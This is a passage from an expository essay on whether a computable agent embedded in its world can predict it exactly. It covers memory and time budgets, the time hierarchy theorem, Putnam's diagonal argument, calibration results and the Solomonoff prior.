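Because an agent in such an environment has a finite number of internal states, Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realize. With a constant input, for instance, an agent with eight internal states must revisit a state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot produce a pattern with a period longer than eight. They add that an agent cannot be arbitrarily small and that the environment may take several steps for each step the agent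 takes. The agent will therefore generally miss the finest details and fastest changes.

The limit applies to what the agent can do and keep track of, but does not prevent it from knowing the law of its world. The rules of the Game of Life fit into the three sentences above, and an agent living on the grid could easily store them.

In the rest of the paper, Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity as a measure of how well an agent can keep adapting. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour when given the agent's past. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity, between an upper and a lower bound.

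No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. A neural network chose a sequence of actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor forecast them. The score was the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that kept learning. To score well, the network had to choose actions that the predictor could forecast accurately only by continuing to learn.

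Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, failed to sustain a high score, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which lack that component, kept their scores high, and their actions settled into a gradually changing wave. Adding layers to these networks helped a great deal, while widening them helped only slightly.

The agents in these experiments observed only their own actions. The results are therefore evidence about which networks can keep learning, but they don't measure what an agent loses by being smaller than its world.

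### Working memory

The storage claim is strongest when applied to the memory required to use a hypothesis. For example, a device might toss a fair coin 1,000 times, show each result, and then show the whole series again in the same order. That description is an exact hypothesis about the device and takes very little memory to store, but using it to predict the second showing exactly requires remembering 1,000 bits.

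Suppose the agent has only 900 bits of memory. When the repetition begins, its memory is in one of $2^{900}$ states, and from each state the agent would predict only one series without a mistake. There are $2^{1000}$ equally likely series, so its chance of predicting the whole repetition correctly is at most one in $2^{100}$. The agent can know exactly how the device works and still be unable to give the probabilities that follow from that knowledge. Writing the results down would solve the problem, but the paper would then be part of the agent's memory.

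An agent therefore cannot make exact predictions in a world where the next observation depends on more information about the past than the agent can store. Whether the agent's own world is like this depends on how that world works, not just on the agent being part of it. Even with enough working memory for a true hypothesis, the agent would still have to finish calculating its prediction before the event happened.

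## Can an agent compute its world fast enough to predict it?

An agent has particular difficulty predicting its own world in time because an exact simulation of that world would have to reproduce the agent's own calculation.

### A budget of steps

Suppose an agent can carry out $T$ computing steps between one percept and its next decision. A Bayesian learner normally runs each hypothesis to find out what probability it gives to the latest percept and to the possible next ones. If the hypotheses cost $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n$ steps per decision, and updating the weights and choosing an action take another $b$ steps, then the agent needs

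$$c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n + b \le T$$

With 1,000 steps per decision, for example, the agent can run three hypotheses that take 200, 300 and 400 steps. That leaves 100 steps for everything else, which is too few for a fourth hypothesis that takes 150. The agent could never use a hypothesis that takes 1,000 steps or more, even if it held no others, which is irreflexivity in terms of running time.

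Suppose the rest of the world carries out 5,000 steps while the agent carries out its 1,000. A program that simulates this world step by step has to reproduce both, so it needs at least 6,000 steps per decision. As with Soares's predictor, more speed does not help. If the agent could run a million steps per decision, the simulation would need at least 1,005,000. If the agent takes $T$ steps and the rest of the world takes $r$, the simulation takes at least $T + r$, so the agent is always at least $r$ steps short.

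The agent could spread the simulation over several decisions, but would fall further and further behind. If it has 1,000 steps per decision and the simulation needs 6,000, then after 600 decisions it has simulated only the first 100. The agent could use the late results to judge whether the hypothesis was right about the past, but not to predict what happens next. Wolpert's self-simulating computer lags behind in the same way.

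Running many hypotheses at once is a smaller problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a non-Bayesian learner that eventually tests infinitely many hypotheses but runs only a finite number at any time. Simulating them takes at most the number of active hypotheses multiplied by the running time of the slowest one. If such a learner added one hypothesis each time its number of decisions grew tenfold, it would be running only seven after a million decisions. The learner is therefore always slower than the hypotheses it tests, by a factor that keeps growing but can grow as slowly as its designers like.

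### The time hierarchy theorem

The step count concerns predicting a world by simulating it. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a theorem that covers every method. It shows that a longer time limit lets computers solve some problems that no program can solve within a shorter one.

*Lecture 5* (Rao, 2024) gives a modern version. Let $r(n)$ and $t(n)$ be two time limits for inputs of length $n$. If $r(n) \log r(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)$, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time proportional to $t(n)$ but not in time proportional to $r(n)$. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about $n^3$ steps but not in about $n^2$.

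The proof constructs a contrarian program, which receives the text of another program $p$ as its input:

1. It runs $p$ on $p$'s own text until its time limit $t(n)$ is up.
2. If $p$ has stopped by then and answered 0, the contrarian program answers 1.
3. In every other case, it answers 0.

Suppose some program within the lower limit $r(n)$ gave the same answers as the contrarian program on every input. Given its own text as input, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. The theorem includes a logarithm because simulating a program takes longer than running it. For a short program, the contrarian program might run out of time before the simulation finishes. Rao's proof avoids this by adding redundant lines to the simulated program, which raises the time limit without changing what the program does.

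For any agent that must make its forecasts within a given time limit, there is therefore a process that takes somewhat longer to compute and that the agent cannot always predict, whatever its method. Shane Legg later proved related limits for predictors, including those with limited computing resources.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular real-world process is unpredictable, because the contrarian program is constructed specifically for the proof. It also applies only to problems with infinitely many possible inputs. An agent that only ever faces a fixed, finite list of inputs could in principle look up the answers in a table, if it had enough memory and someone had already computed the answers.

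### Forecasting a decision

*A Turing Test for Free Will* (Lloyd, 2012) applies the theorem to decisions. Lloyd defines a decider as any system whose decision-making a computer could simulate, and he considers only yes-or-no decisions. Each decider has $T$ steps to answer, and failing to answer in time counts as "no".

Suppose there were a general forecasting method that took a description of any decider and any problem and worked out the decision within the same deadline. Someone could then build a new decider $g$. When $g$ receives the description of a decider $k$, it uses the method to forecast what $k$ will answer when given its own description, and then answers the opposite:

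$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k)$$

Here $f(k, k)$ is the forecast. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so $g$ also meets the deadline, and the method should be able to forecast $g$ too. But when $g$ receives its own description, it does the opposite of what the method forecasts. A method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it is forecasting.

Lloyd extends the proof to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. Such a decider cannot answer every question about its own decisions in the time it takes to make them.

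The proof shows only that some decisions are hard to predict. Lloyd gives an example of an easy one. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant, where he studied the menu at length and then always ordered the chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order before he did. Lloyd also claims that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. His proof does not support that claim, because it does not show how common the hard cases are.

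Lloyd's result is also about the number of steps a computation takes, not how long they take. He imagines a computer that carries out more steps per second than somebody's brain, so it can simulate the brain faster than real time and announce the person's decision in advance. An agent has no such advantage when it forecasts its own decision, because it has to run both the forecast and the decision on the same hardware.

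### Shortcuts

Most things an agent might want to predict fall between the problems constructed for these theorems and the easy case of Lloyd's lunch. How much computation they take to predict depends on whether there is a shortcut. A program that adds the whole numbers from one to a million takes a million steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once.

Physics has many shortcuts like this. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of gas planets, whose orbits astronomers can approximate well with Kepler's laws without tracking any gas molecules. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so anyone who wants to know the outcome has to work through nearly every detail. Under one formal definition, a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for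 $f(n)$ essentially also has to compute $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n-1)$. Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

They conjecture that a universal computer can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it has. They allow for exceptions, such as programs with obvious inefficiencies. They have neither proved the conjecture nor settled on its exact formulation. The step count therefore shows only that an agent cannot simulate its world step by step in time. To conclude that it cannot compute an exact hypothesis in time, we also have to assume that its world has no sufficiently fast shortcut.

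### Simple percepts in a complex world

A Bayesian hypothesis only has to assign probabilities to the agent's percepts. An agent in a building full of supercomputers might only ever see a lamp that switches on and off every second. Its prior can then easily be realizable, because the hypothesis "on, off, on, off" is exactly true and takes one or two steps to apply, whatever the supercomputers are doing.

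An approximate model can also predict observations exactly when the agent's senses are coarse. An agent that sees a planet's position only to the nearest degree may predict every reading correctly from Kepler's laws. These predictions can fail when the planet is so close to the boundary between two readings that the details Kepler's laws leave out determine which one appears.

But a small percept can still take a lot of computation to predict. The problems in the time hierarchy theorem have one-bit answers, and no program within the lower time limit can solve them. If somebody wires the lamp to one of the supercomputers so that it shows the result of a million-step calculation, the agent still receives one bit at a time. But if the calculation has no shortcut, an agent with 1,000 steps per decision can no longer predict the lamp exactly. So the objection holds only while the results of longer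 calculations do not reach the agent's senses. An agent that talks to people or uses other computers receives such results all the time.

Percepts may also be simple in some respects and complex in others. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. Suppose a long calculation produces the remaining bits. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to those bits too. The agent could use a hypothesis that treats them as fair coin flips, which takes little computation and predicts the zeros correctly, but this is not the true environment. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can include every distribution in which the alternate bits are 0. Such a hypothesis is true and simple to state, but it does not predict the remaining bits.

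### Copies of the agent

The step count includes $T$ steps for simulating the agent itself. An agent can often skip this simulation because it will carry out those steps anyway. For example, AIXI's environment programs receive AIXI's actions as input.

The same trick works for an exact copy of the agent that always receives the same inputs. Suppose the agent and its copy each take 1,000 steps per decision, and the rest of their world takes 300. Simulating everything would take at least 2,300 steps. But the agent could instead use the hypothesis that the copy does "whatever I output". Looking up its own output takes a step or two, so computing the hypothesis takes little more than 300 steps, which is within the agent's limit. A thousand such copies would add very little, provided that the agent does not need to track each one separately. A world can therefore contain far more computation than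 the agent performs and still have an exact hypothesis that the agent has time to compute.

This works only if the copy's inputs match the agent's. If the agent sees a green light and the copy sees a red one, the agent's own output no longer shows what the copy will do. The agent would have to work out what it would have done if it had seen red, which may take another 1,000 steps. Ten copies with ten different inputs could take 10,000 steps. The agent might save some steps if the calculations overlap, but they won't always.

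A stronger agent causes a similar problem. Suppose another machine runs the same program but has 2,000 steps per decision. The first 1,000 may match the agent's own calculation, but the agent does not compute the second 1,000, which may change the decision.

The hypothesis that a copy will do "whatever I output" gives no definite prediction until the agent has decided. Before then, the agent can reason that if it goes left, so will its copy. This is enough to compare its options, but not to find out which way the copy will go. An agent's calculations can also affect its world in ways that its output does not reveal, for example by heating its processor. If the agent can read the processor's temperature, predicting that reading exactly may require details of the calculation itself.

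### Learning a rule without being able to apply it

The argument so far assumes that an agent has to run a hypothesis to learn whether it is true. A commenter on Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* challenged this with an example from graph theory.

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A clique is a group of points in which a line joins every pair, and an independent set is a group in which no line joins any pair. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph, and the learner has only two hypotheses:

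- The number is the size of the graph's largest clique.
- The number is the size of its largest independent set.

Both sizes are hard to compute in general. A learner could check every group of points, but the number of groups grows from 64 in a graph of 6 points to about $10^{30}$ in a graph of 100. An efficient method for either task would prove that P = NP, which means that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. The question was still open in late November 2026.

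The learner can still identify the rule with one question if it can choose the graph. Suppose it asks about a graph of five points with every pair joined. The largest clique contains all five points and the largest independent set contains only one, so an answer of 5 means the rule concerns cliques and an answer of 1 means it concerns independent sets. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning depends on the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

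A variant of the example does not depend on P and NP. It uses the contrarian program from the time hierarchy theorem and a second program that always gives the opposite answer. No program can compute either one's answers within the lower time limit. But the learner can again tell which of the two it faces with one question, because when asked about a program that immediately answers 1, the contrarian program answers 0 and its opposite answers 1.

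These examples are a problem for step 6 of the numbered argument, which says that an agent's prior gives non-zero probability only to hypotheses the agent can use. The learner here can give each rule a probability of one half, which makes its prior realizable, and update correctly on the answer to its question. It can then name the rule perfectly, but knowing the rule may help it very little in predicting the number for a complicated graph of 1,000 points. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem still applies to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would derive from this prior, but the learner cannot compute those probabilities.

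The commenter acknowledges that the example may use a different definition of learning from Gelb's. In one standard definition, the learner sees random examples labeled yes or no and, with high probability, must produce a rule that is right about nearly all new cases. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, requires that a computer can apply this rule in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. He proves that a class of rules is hard to learn in this sense if small circuits cannot evaluate its members, where a circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of a given size. If small circuits cannot find the largest clique in a graph, a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, then the learner in the example can name the rule but cannot learn it by Schapire's definition.

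### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agreed with the commenter's point but called it "mostly immaterial". She replied that, outside contrived examples, a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She considers it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe, so she concludes that non-realizability is unavoidable.

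She argues for one part of this, that the class must be broad. People build learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the agent will need to know, and writing in even what they do know would take too much work. The class therefore has to be extremely broad and mostly uninformative. The clique example doesn't meet this condition, because whoever set it up already knew that only two rules were possible.

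She offers no proof of her claim that broad, learnable classes rarely contain infeasible hypotheses, but the example gives some reason to believe it. The learner's question worked because both hypotheses were easy to evaluate on the chosen graph and gave different answers there. To tell apart a million hypotheses with yes-or-no questions, a learner needs at least 20 questions in the worst case, and for each question it has to know which answer each remaining hypothesis implies. It is hard to see how a learner could find such questions for a broad class of programs that it cannot run.

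Schapire's theorem supports the same judgment if learning a rule includes being able to predict with it, but it does not rule out an exact hypothesis about the universe. His notion of feasibility allows any polynomial running time, so it ignores the difference between 1,000 steps and 6,000, which matters to an agent that has to act on time. Kosoy's conclusion excludes the exact hypothesis on grounds of time only if we also assume that no shortcut for computing the universe is fast enough for the agent to use.

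## Why does every computable predictor fail on some computable sequence?

Even with unlimited memory and time, no computer program can learn to predict every computable world. For any program that makes predictions, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always produces the outcome to which the first assigns a lower probability. This self-contradiction argument does not depend on the agent being smaller or slower than the world.

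### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule for measuring how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct rule, a machine that followed it would be the cleverest possible learner. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, but Putnam proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

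Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. Take any computable predictor $p$. It receives the outcomes so far, $x$, each of them 0 or 1, and gives a probability $p(x, a)$ that the next outcome is $a$. Now build a sequence as follows:

1. Run $p$ on the outcomes so far to get its probabilities for 0 and for 1.
2. These add up to one, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. Make that outcome the next one, choosing 0 if there is a tie.
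3. Go back to step 1.

The sequence is computable, because these instructions are themselves a program, made up of the text of $p$ and a short loop. An outcome to which $p$ gave a probability of at most 1/2 costs it at least one bit of log loss, so after $n$ outcomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_1 \ldots x_{t-1},\, x_t) \;\ge\; n$$

A forecaster who answered "one half" every time would lose exactly $n$ bits. One who knew the program would lose nothing.

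Step 2 assumes that we can tell whether a probability is above one half. *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting* (V'yugin, 2006) points out that no algorithm can do this for every real number. If $p$ gives its probabilities as fractions, the problem doesn't arise. Otherwise, we can compute each probability to within 0.001 and pick the outcome that looks less likely. Its true probability is then at most 0.501, so $p$'s log loss on each outcome is still at least 0.997 bits.

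Suppose $p$ is a Bayesian mixture. If its hypothesis class contained the defeating sequence with weight $w$, its total loss on that sequence could never exceed $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. But the loss grows without limit, so the sequence is not in the class. Every computable mixture therefore gives zero prior probability to some computable, deterministic world.

Domination also tells us how the hypotheses in the class do on this sequence. For every $\mu_i$ with weight $w(i)$,

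$$-\log_2 \mu_i(x_1 \ldots x_n) \;\ge\; n - \log_2(1/w(i))$$

For example, a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024 never gets more than ten bits ahead of a predictor that always assigns probability one half. None of the learner's hypotheses captures the exact rule that the sequence follows.

### Defeating Laplace's rule

The table shows Putnam's construction applied to Laplace's rule of succession, which Gelb's learner used to forecast coin flips.

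| Outcome number | Ones so far | Probability of 1 | Outcome chosen | Loss in bits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 | 7.13 |

The sequence that defeats the rule is 010101 and so on forever. Whenever the numbers of zeros and ones are equal, the next outcome is 0. Zeros are then one ahead, so the rule considers 1 less likely, and the next outcome is 1. After 100 outcomes the rule has lost about 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits lost by ignoring the data and assigning each outcome probability 1/2.

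We could repair the learner by adding the hypothesis that the outcomes alternate, starting with 0. Suppose this hypothesis gets half the prior weight and Laplace's rule gets the other half. The new learner assigns probability 3/4 to the first outcome being 0, so the construction chooses 1. This refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The next outcome is 0, and then 01 repeats forever. The repaired learner can predict the old sequence but fails on the new one, which begins 10010101. Any further computable repair would also fail on some computable sequence.

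### Can a learner keep adding hypotheses?

Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, a law that makes every prime-numbered position in a sequence red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it, and that an adequate formal rule would therefore have to as well.

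Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span would avoid the problem if the laws are also deterministic, since a program can then list them all and a computable mixture can include them all. The prior would be realizable if the world obeyed one of these laws, but it is logically possible that the world does not.

Putnam believed that scientists escape his argument because they can think of new theories. In his account of their method, they accept the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data and keep it until the data refute it. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and never give it up.

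Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, agrees with earlier critics that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. The method works only as well as the hypotheses it is given. If a program supplies them, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. An agent that keeps extending its hypothesis class by computable means therefore still fails on some computable sequence. No program can supply every computable hypothesis and nothing else. If the hypotheses come from outside, a Bayesian could use them too.

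### How complex does a predictor have to be?

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) defines the complexity $K$ of a predictor or a sequence as the length of the shortest program that computes it. The predictors guess the next bit rather than giving probabilities, and they have unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

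A predictor can learn some sequences that are more complex than itself, if complexity means the length of the shortest description. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, even though the shortest program for such a sequence is usually about a million bits long.

A simple prior can also be realizable for all these sequences at once. For every finite string of $\ell$ bits, assign a weight of $2^{-(2\ell+1)}$ to the hypothesis that the sequence starts with that string and continues with zeros forever. The weights sum to one, and a short program can compute the mixture, even though most of the hypotheses in it are far more complex than that program.

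But every predictor also fails on a sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. Let $\omega$ be the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what predictor $p$ guesses. A program for $\omega$ needs only the shortest program for $p$ and a fixed number of bits, $c$, for reversing the guesses:

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

If $c$ were 100, for instance, a 5,000-bit predictor would be wrong every time on some sequence with a complexity of at most 5,100 bits.

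This sets a minimum complexity for powerful predictors. Suppose $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$. It cannot learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. Therefore $n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$, which means that

$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor barely more complex than this is enough. The difficulty in building one is that some programs of up to $n$ bits print forever while others get stuck, and no general method can tell which are which. Legg's predictor only has to store how many of them print forever, a number he calls $h$. After $k$ outcomes, it does the following:

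1. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed at least $k+1$ bits.
2. It looks among these for a program whose first $k$ bits match the outcomes so far, and guesses that program's next bit.

When $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ programs that print forever print $k$ bits, and those bits tell their sequences apart. From then on the predictor is always right. Since $h$ is less than $2^{n+1}$, storing it takes about $n$ bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

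Reasoning alone would not let anyone build a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, unless $n$ is small. Legg proves that every consistent formal system has a limit on $n$, beyond which no one can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all of these sequences. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems.

So an agent can be simpler than its own world. It needs to be about as complex as the most complex world it might face only if it must be able to learn every world up to that complexity.

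### Limits on time and memory

Legg's proof that every predictor has a sequence that defeats it requires only that reversing a bit adds little complexity, so it also works if complexity means the time or memory needed to produce each bit. If a predictor takes 1,000 steps to make a guess, a program that runs the predictor and reverses its guess needs only a few more. The contrarian program in the time hierarchy theorem needs a larger margin of extra time because it has to defeat every program within the time limit, not just one.

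Limiting only the world's computing time, by contrast, makes the world learnable by a predictor that can compute far more than the world does. Legg describes a short, fixed predictor that, after $n$ outcomes, runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts with the first one on its list that matches the data. It learns every sequence that some program generates in fewer than $2^n$ steps for the $n$th bit, apart from a finite number of early bits. But after 50 outcomes this predictor would need about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps for one guess, and an embedded agent always has less computing power than its world.

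### Calibrated forecasts

Statisticians came to a similar result by studying calibration, the requirement that events forecast at 30%, say, happen 30% of the time.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. She must be equally certain of this for any selection of days she could make in advance, such as all days that follow a rainy one. Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a rational person should not rule that out. He doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not prove that none could.

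Whether forecasts look calibrated can depend on which days we select. On the alternating sequence 0101..., Laplace's forecasts approach one half and half of the outcomes are ones, so the forecasts look calibrated overall. But if we select only the days that follow a 1, every outcome is 0, while the forecasts still approach one half.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) answers Dawid's question with an example in which the actual chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast $x$ is at most one half, the actual chance is $x + 1/2$. Otherwise it is $1 - x$. A forecast of 30% is then followed by rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 70% is followed by rain 30% of the time. The forecast never equals the actual chance, so the forecaster is miscalibrated whatever her prior is.

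Dawid published a reply with a different proof and concluded that "there is no universal algorithm" for induction. In the simplest version of the argument, which involves no randomness, it rains if the forecast probability of rain is below one half and stays dry otherwise, so low forecasts are always followed by rain and high ones never are.

Mark Schervish replied to Oakes in the same year. Belot reports in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) that Schervish proved that every forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences. There are even uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster is miscalibrated. Schervish concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid countered that the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails must in some sense be rare, since every computable Bayesian assigns probability zero to the whole set of them.

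Belot argues that failure is typical in the topological sense. A property of sequences is typical in this sense if the second player can always bring it about in a game where two players take turns extending a sequence of zeros and ones, each adding as many as they like. In Belot's argument, the second player makes the forecaster miscalibrated by adding, on each turn, the outcomes that the forecaster considers less likely until the average error is at least 0.25, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the other days. She can do this on every turn whatever the first player does, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated.

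But this kind of typicality is a poor guide to which sequences we should expect to see. The second player could also add a long run of ones on one turn and a longer run of zeros on the next. By the same definition, then, the share of ones in a typical sequence swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero.

### Hiding the forecast

An adversary who controls the weather can defeat a forecaster in this way only if they know the forecast before choosing the weather. V'yugin describes how Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used this fact in 1998 to get around Oakes's example. Their forecaster picks each forecast partly at random. The adversary may know the method and its probabilities, but has to choose the weather before seeing the forecast drawn.

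Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide between forecasts of 49% and 51%. An adversary who sees the forecast can make it rain on all the 49% days and none of the 51% days. If the adversary cannot see the coin and makes it rain on half of all days, it will rain on about half of the days with each forecast, so both forecasts will be wrong by only about one percentage point. If it rains much more or less often than half the time, the forecaster can notice and move to higher or lower forecasts.

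The forecaster doesn't need to randomize if the tests of calibration change smoothly with the forecast. In a version by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, a sceptic tries to make money from the forecaster's errors. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for each possible forecast $p$, and then wins $S(p)(x - p)$, where $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always stop the sceptic from winning anything. If the stake is zero at some $p$, the forecaster chooses that $p$. Otherwise the stake has the same sign everywhere, and the forecaster chooses 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The adversary in Oakes's example avoids this by treating forecasts just below and just above one half in opposite ways.

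These methods restore calibration but not accuracy. Legg notes that if a predictor guesses at random, a program can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit. The predictor is then right about half the time at best, while a predictor that does not randomize can be made wrong every time. Randomizing therefore does little for an agent that needs to know what will happen.

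V'yugin also proves a stronger negative result, using a machine that combines coin tosses with an ordinary program. With a probability as close to one as we like, the machine produces a single sequence on which every computable forecaster is miscalibrated. The sequence depends on the coin tosses, so it is not computable. No program can compute the machine's true probabilities for the next outcome either, because by Dawid's theorem a forecaster that used them would almost certainly be calibrated.

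### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior learns every computable sequence only because it is not itself computable. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin came close to a computable prior by using a wider class of probability rules, for which the usual diagonal argument fails.

Suppose a program could list all the programs that take a number, return a number and always finish. Call them $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on. The function $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would then be a program that always finishes, but it would differ from each $f_i$ on input $i$, so it would not be on the list. Therefore no program can produce such a list. A program can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. This leads to no contradiction, because $g(i)$ never finishes if $f_i(i)$ never finishes.

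The corresponding step for probabilities is to allow programs that may stop producing output. Consider a program that tosses a fair coin and prints zeros forever if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program tosses again, printing ones forever on heads and nothing at all on tails. The first bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. The remaining quarter is the probability that no bit ever appears. A rule $\nu$ that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure, and it only has to satisfy

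$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x)$$

The semimeasures that arise from such programs are semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates of $\nu(x)$ that never decrease and converge to the true value, though we never know how close they are. The Solomonoff prior $M$ is itself one of these semimeasures and dominates all the others.

To make predictions, however, we need the ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$. As the estimates of its two parts rise, the ratio can move either way. If the estimates rise from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.12 and 0.30, for example, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to prove that the ratios are not semicomputable:

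1. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates of the ratios.
2. $M$ learns the sequence that consists only of ones, so after enough ones it gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The rising estimates would eventually reveal this. Add ones until they do, and then add a 0.
3. $M$ also learns the sequence that continues from here with ones forever. Add ones until the estimates again show a probability above 1/2, add another 0, and repeat.

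The resulting sequence is computable, but $M$ gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that $M$ learns every computable sequence, so the program in step 1 cannot exist.

The predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but the guesses may go up or down on the way, and we never know when they have settled. Anyone using them must decide when to stop refining a guess and act on it. A machine can make that decision only by a computable rule, and Sterkenburg points out that using such a rule results in a computable predictor, to which Putnam's proof applies.

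Widening the class again, to include all limit-computable predictors, does not help. By the same proof as before, each of them fails on some limit-computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. He concludes that Solomonoff and Levin's strategy does not escape Putnam's argument.

### What a computable Bayesian has to give up

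A computable predictor can do better if it is allowed to make no prediction in some cases. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot describes a machine that Karlis Podnieks designed in 1975, whose share of mistakes falls to zero on every computable sequence. After $n$ outcomes, it runs the first $\log_2 n$ programs from a list of all programs in parallel until one of them reproduces the data and prints another bit, which the machine uses as its prediction. A program that leads to a mistake no longer fits the data, so the machine never uses it again. It therefore makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million.

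Putnam's construction does not work against this machine because, for some data, none of the programs ever gives an answer. The machine then runs forever, and so does any program that waits for the machine's prediction in order to output the opposite.

A Bayesian must always assign a probability to the next outcome. Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can still imitate Podnieks's machine. The Bayesian starts with a probability of one half and runs the machine. If the machine answers after $k$ steps, the Bayesian shifts the probability towards that answer by $1/10^{k+1}$. If it never answers, the probability stays at one half. We can compute this probability as precisely as we like without knowing whether the machine will answer, because late answers hardly change it.

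This Bayesian nearly always considers the right outcome more likely, but only slightly. If the machine takes six steps to answer, for example, the Bayesian gives that outcome a probability of 0.5000001. The log loss is then almost one bit per outcome, nearly the same as for someone who has learned nothing.

Belot proves that Bayesians cannot entirely avoid this limitation. If a computable prior becomes ever more confident of the right outcomes on every sequence in a collection, then a single program can list a family of sequences that includes the whole collection. Many learnable collections are not contained in any such family. In one of them, every sequence begins with a number of zeros followed by a 1. The number of zeros gives the position, on a standard list of all programs, of a program that computes the whole sequence. A machine can learn any of these sequences by counting the zeros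 and running that program, and it makes only one mistake, when the first 1 appears.

No computable prior can become confident on all these sequences. If it favours the right outcome from some point on in every one of them, then for any margin around one half, however small, there is a sequence on which its forecasts keep falling within that margin forever. Belot also shows that such a prior cannot give a total probability of one to the computable sequences. An agent that knew for certain that a program was producing its data could not include this knowledge in its prior.

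### From some possible world to the actual one

Putnam's proof shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but not that one such sequence defeats every predictor. Legg points out that each computable sequence has a predictor that never makes a mistake on it, because the predictor runs the program that generates the sequence. This predictor is hardly more complex than the sequence itself. The proof therefore rules out a computable prior that is realizable in every computable world, but not one that is realizable in ours.

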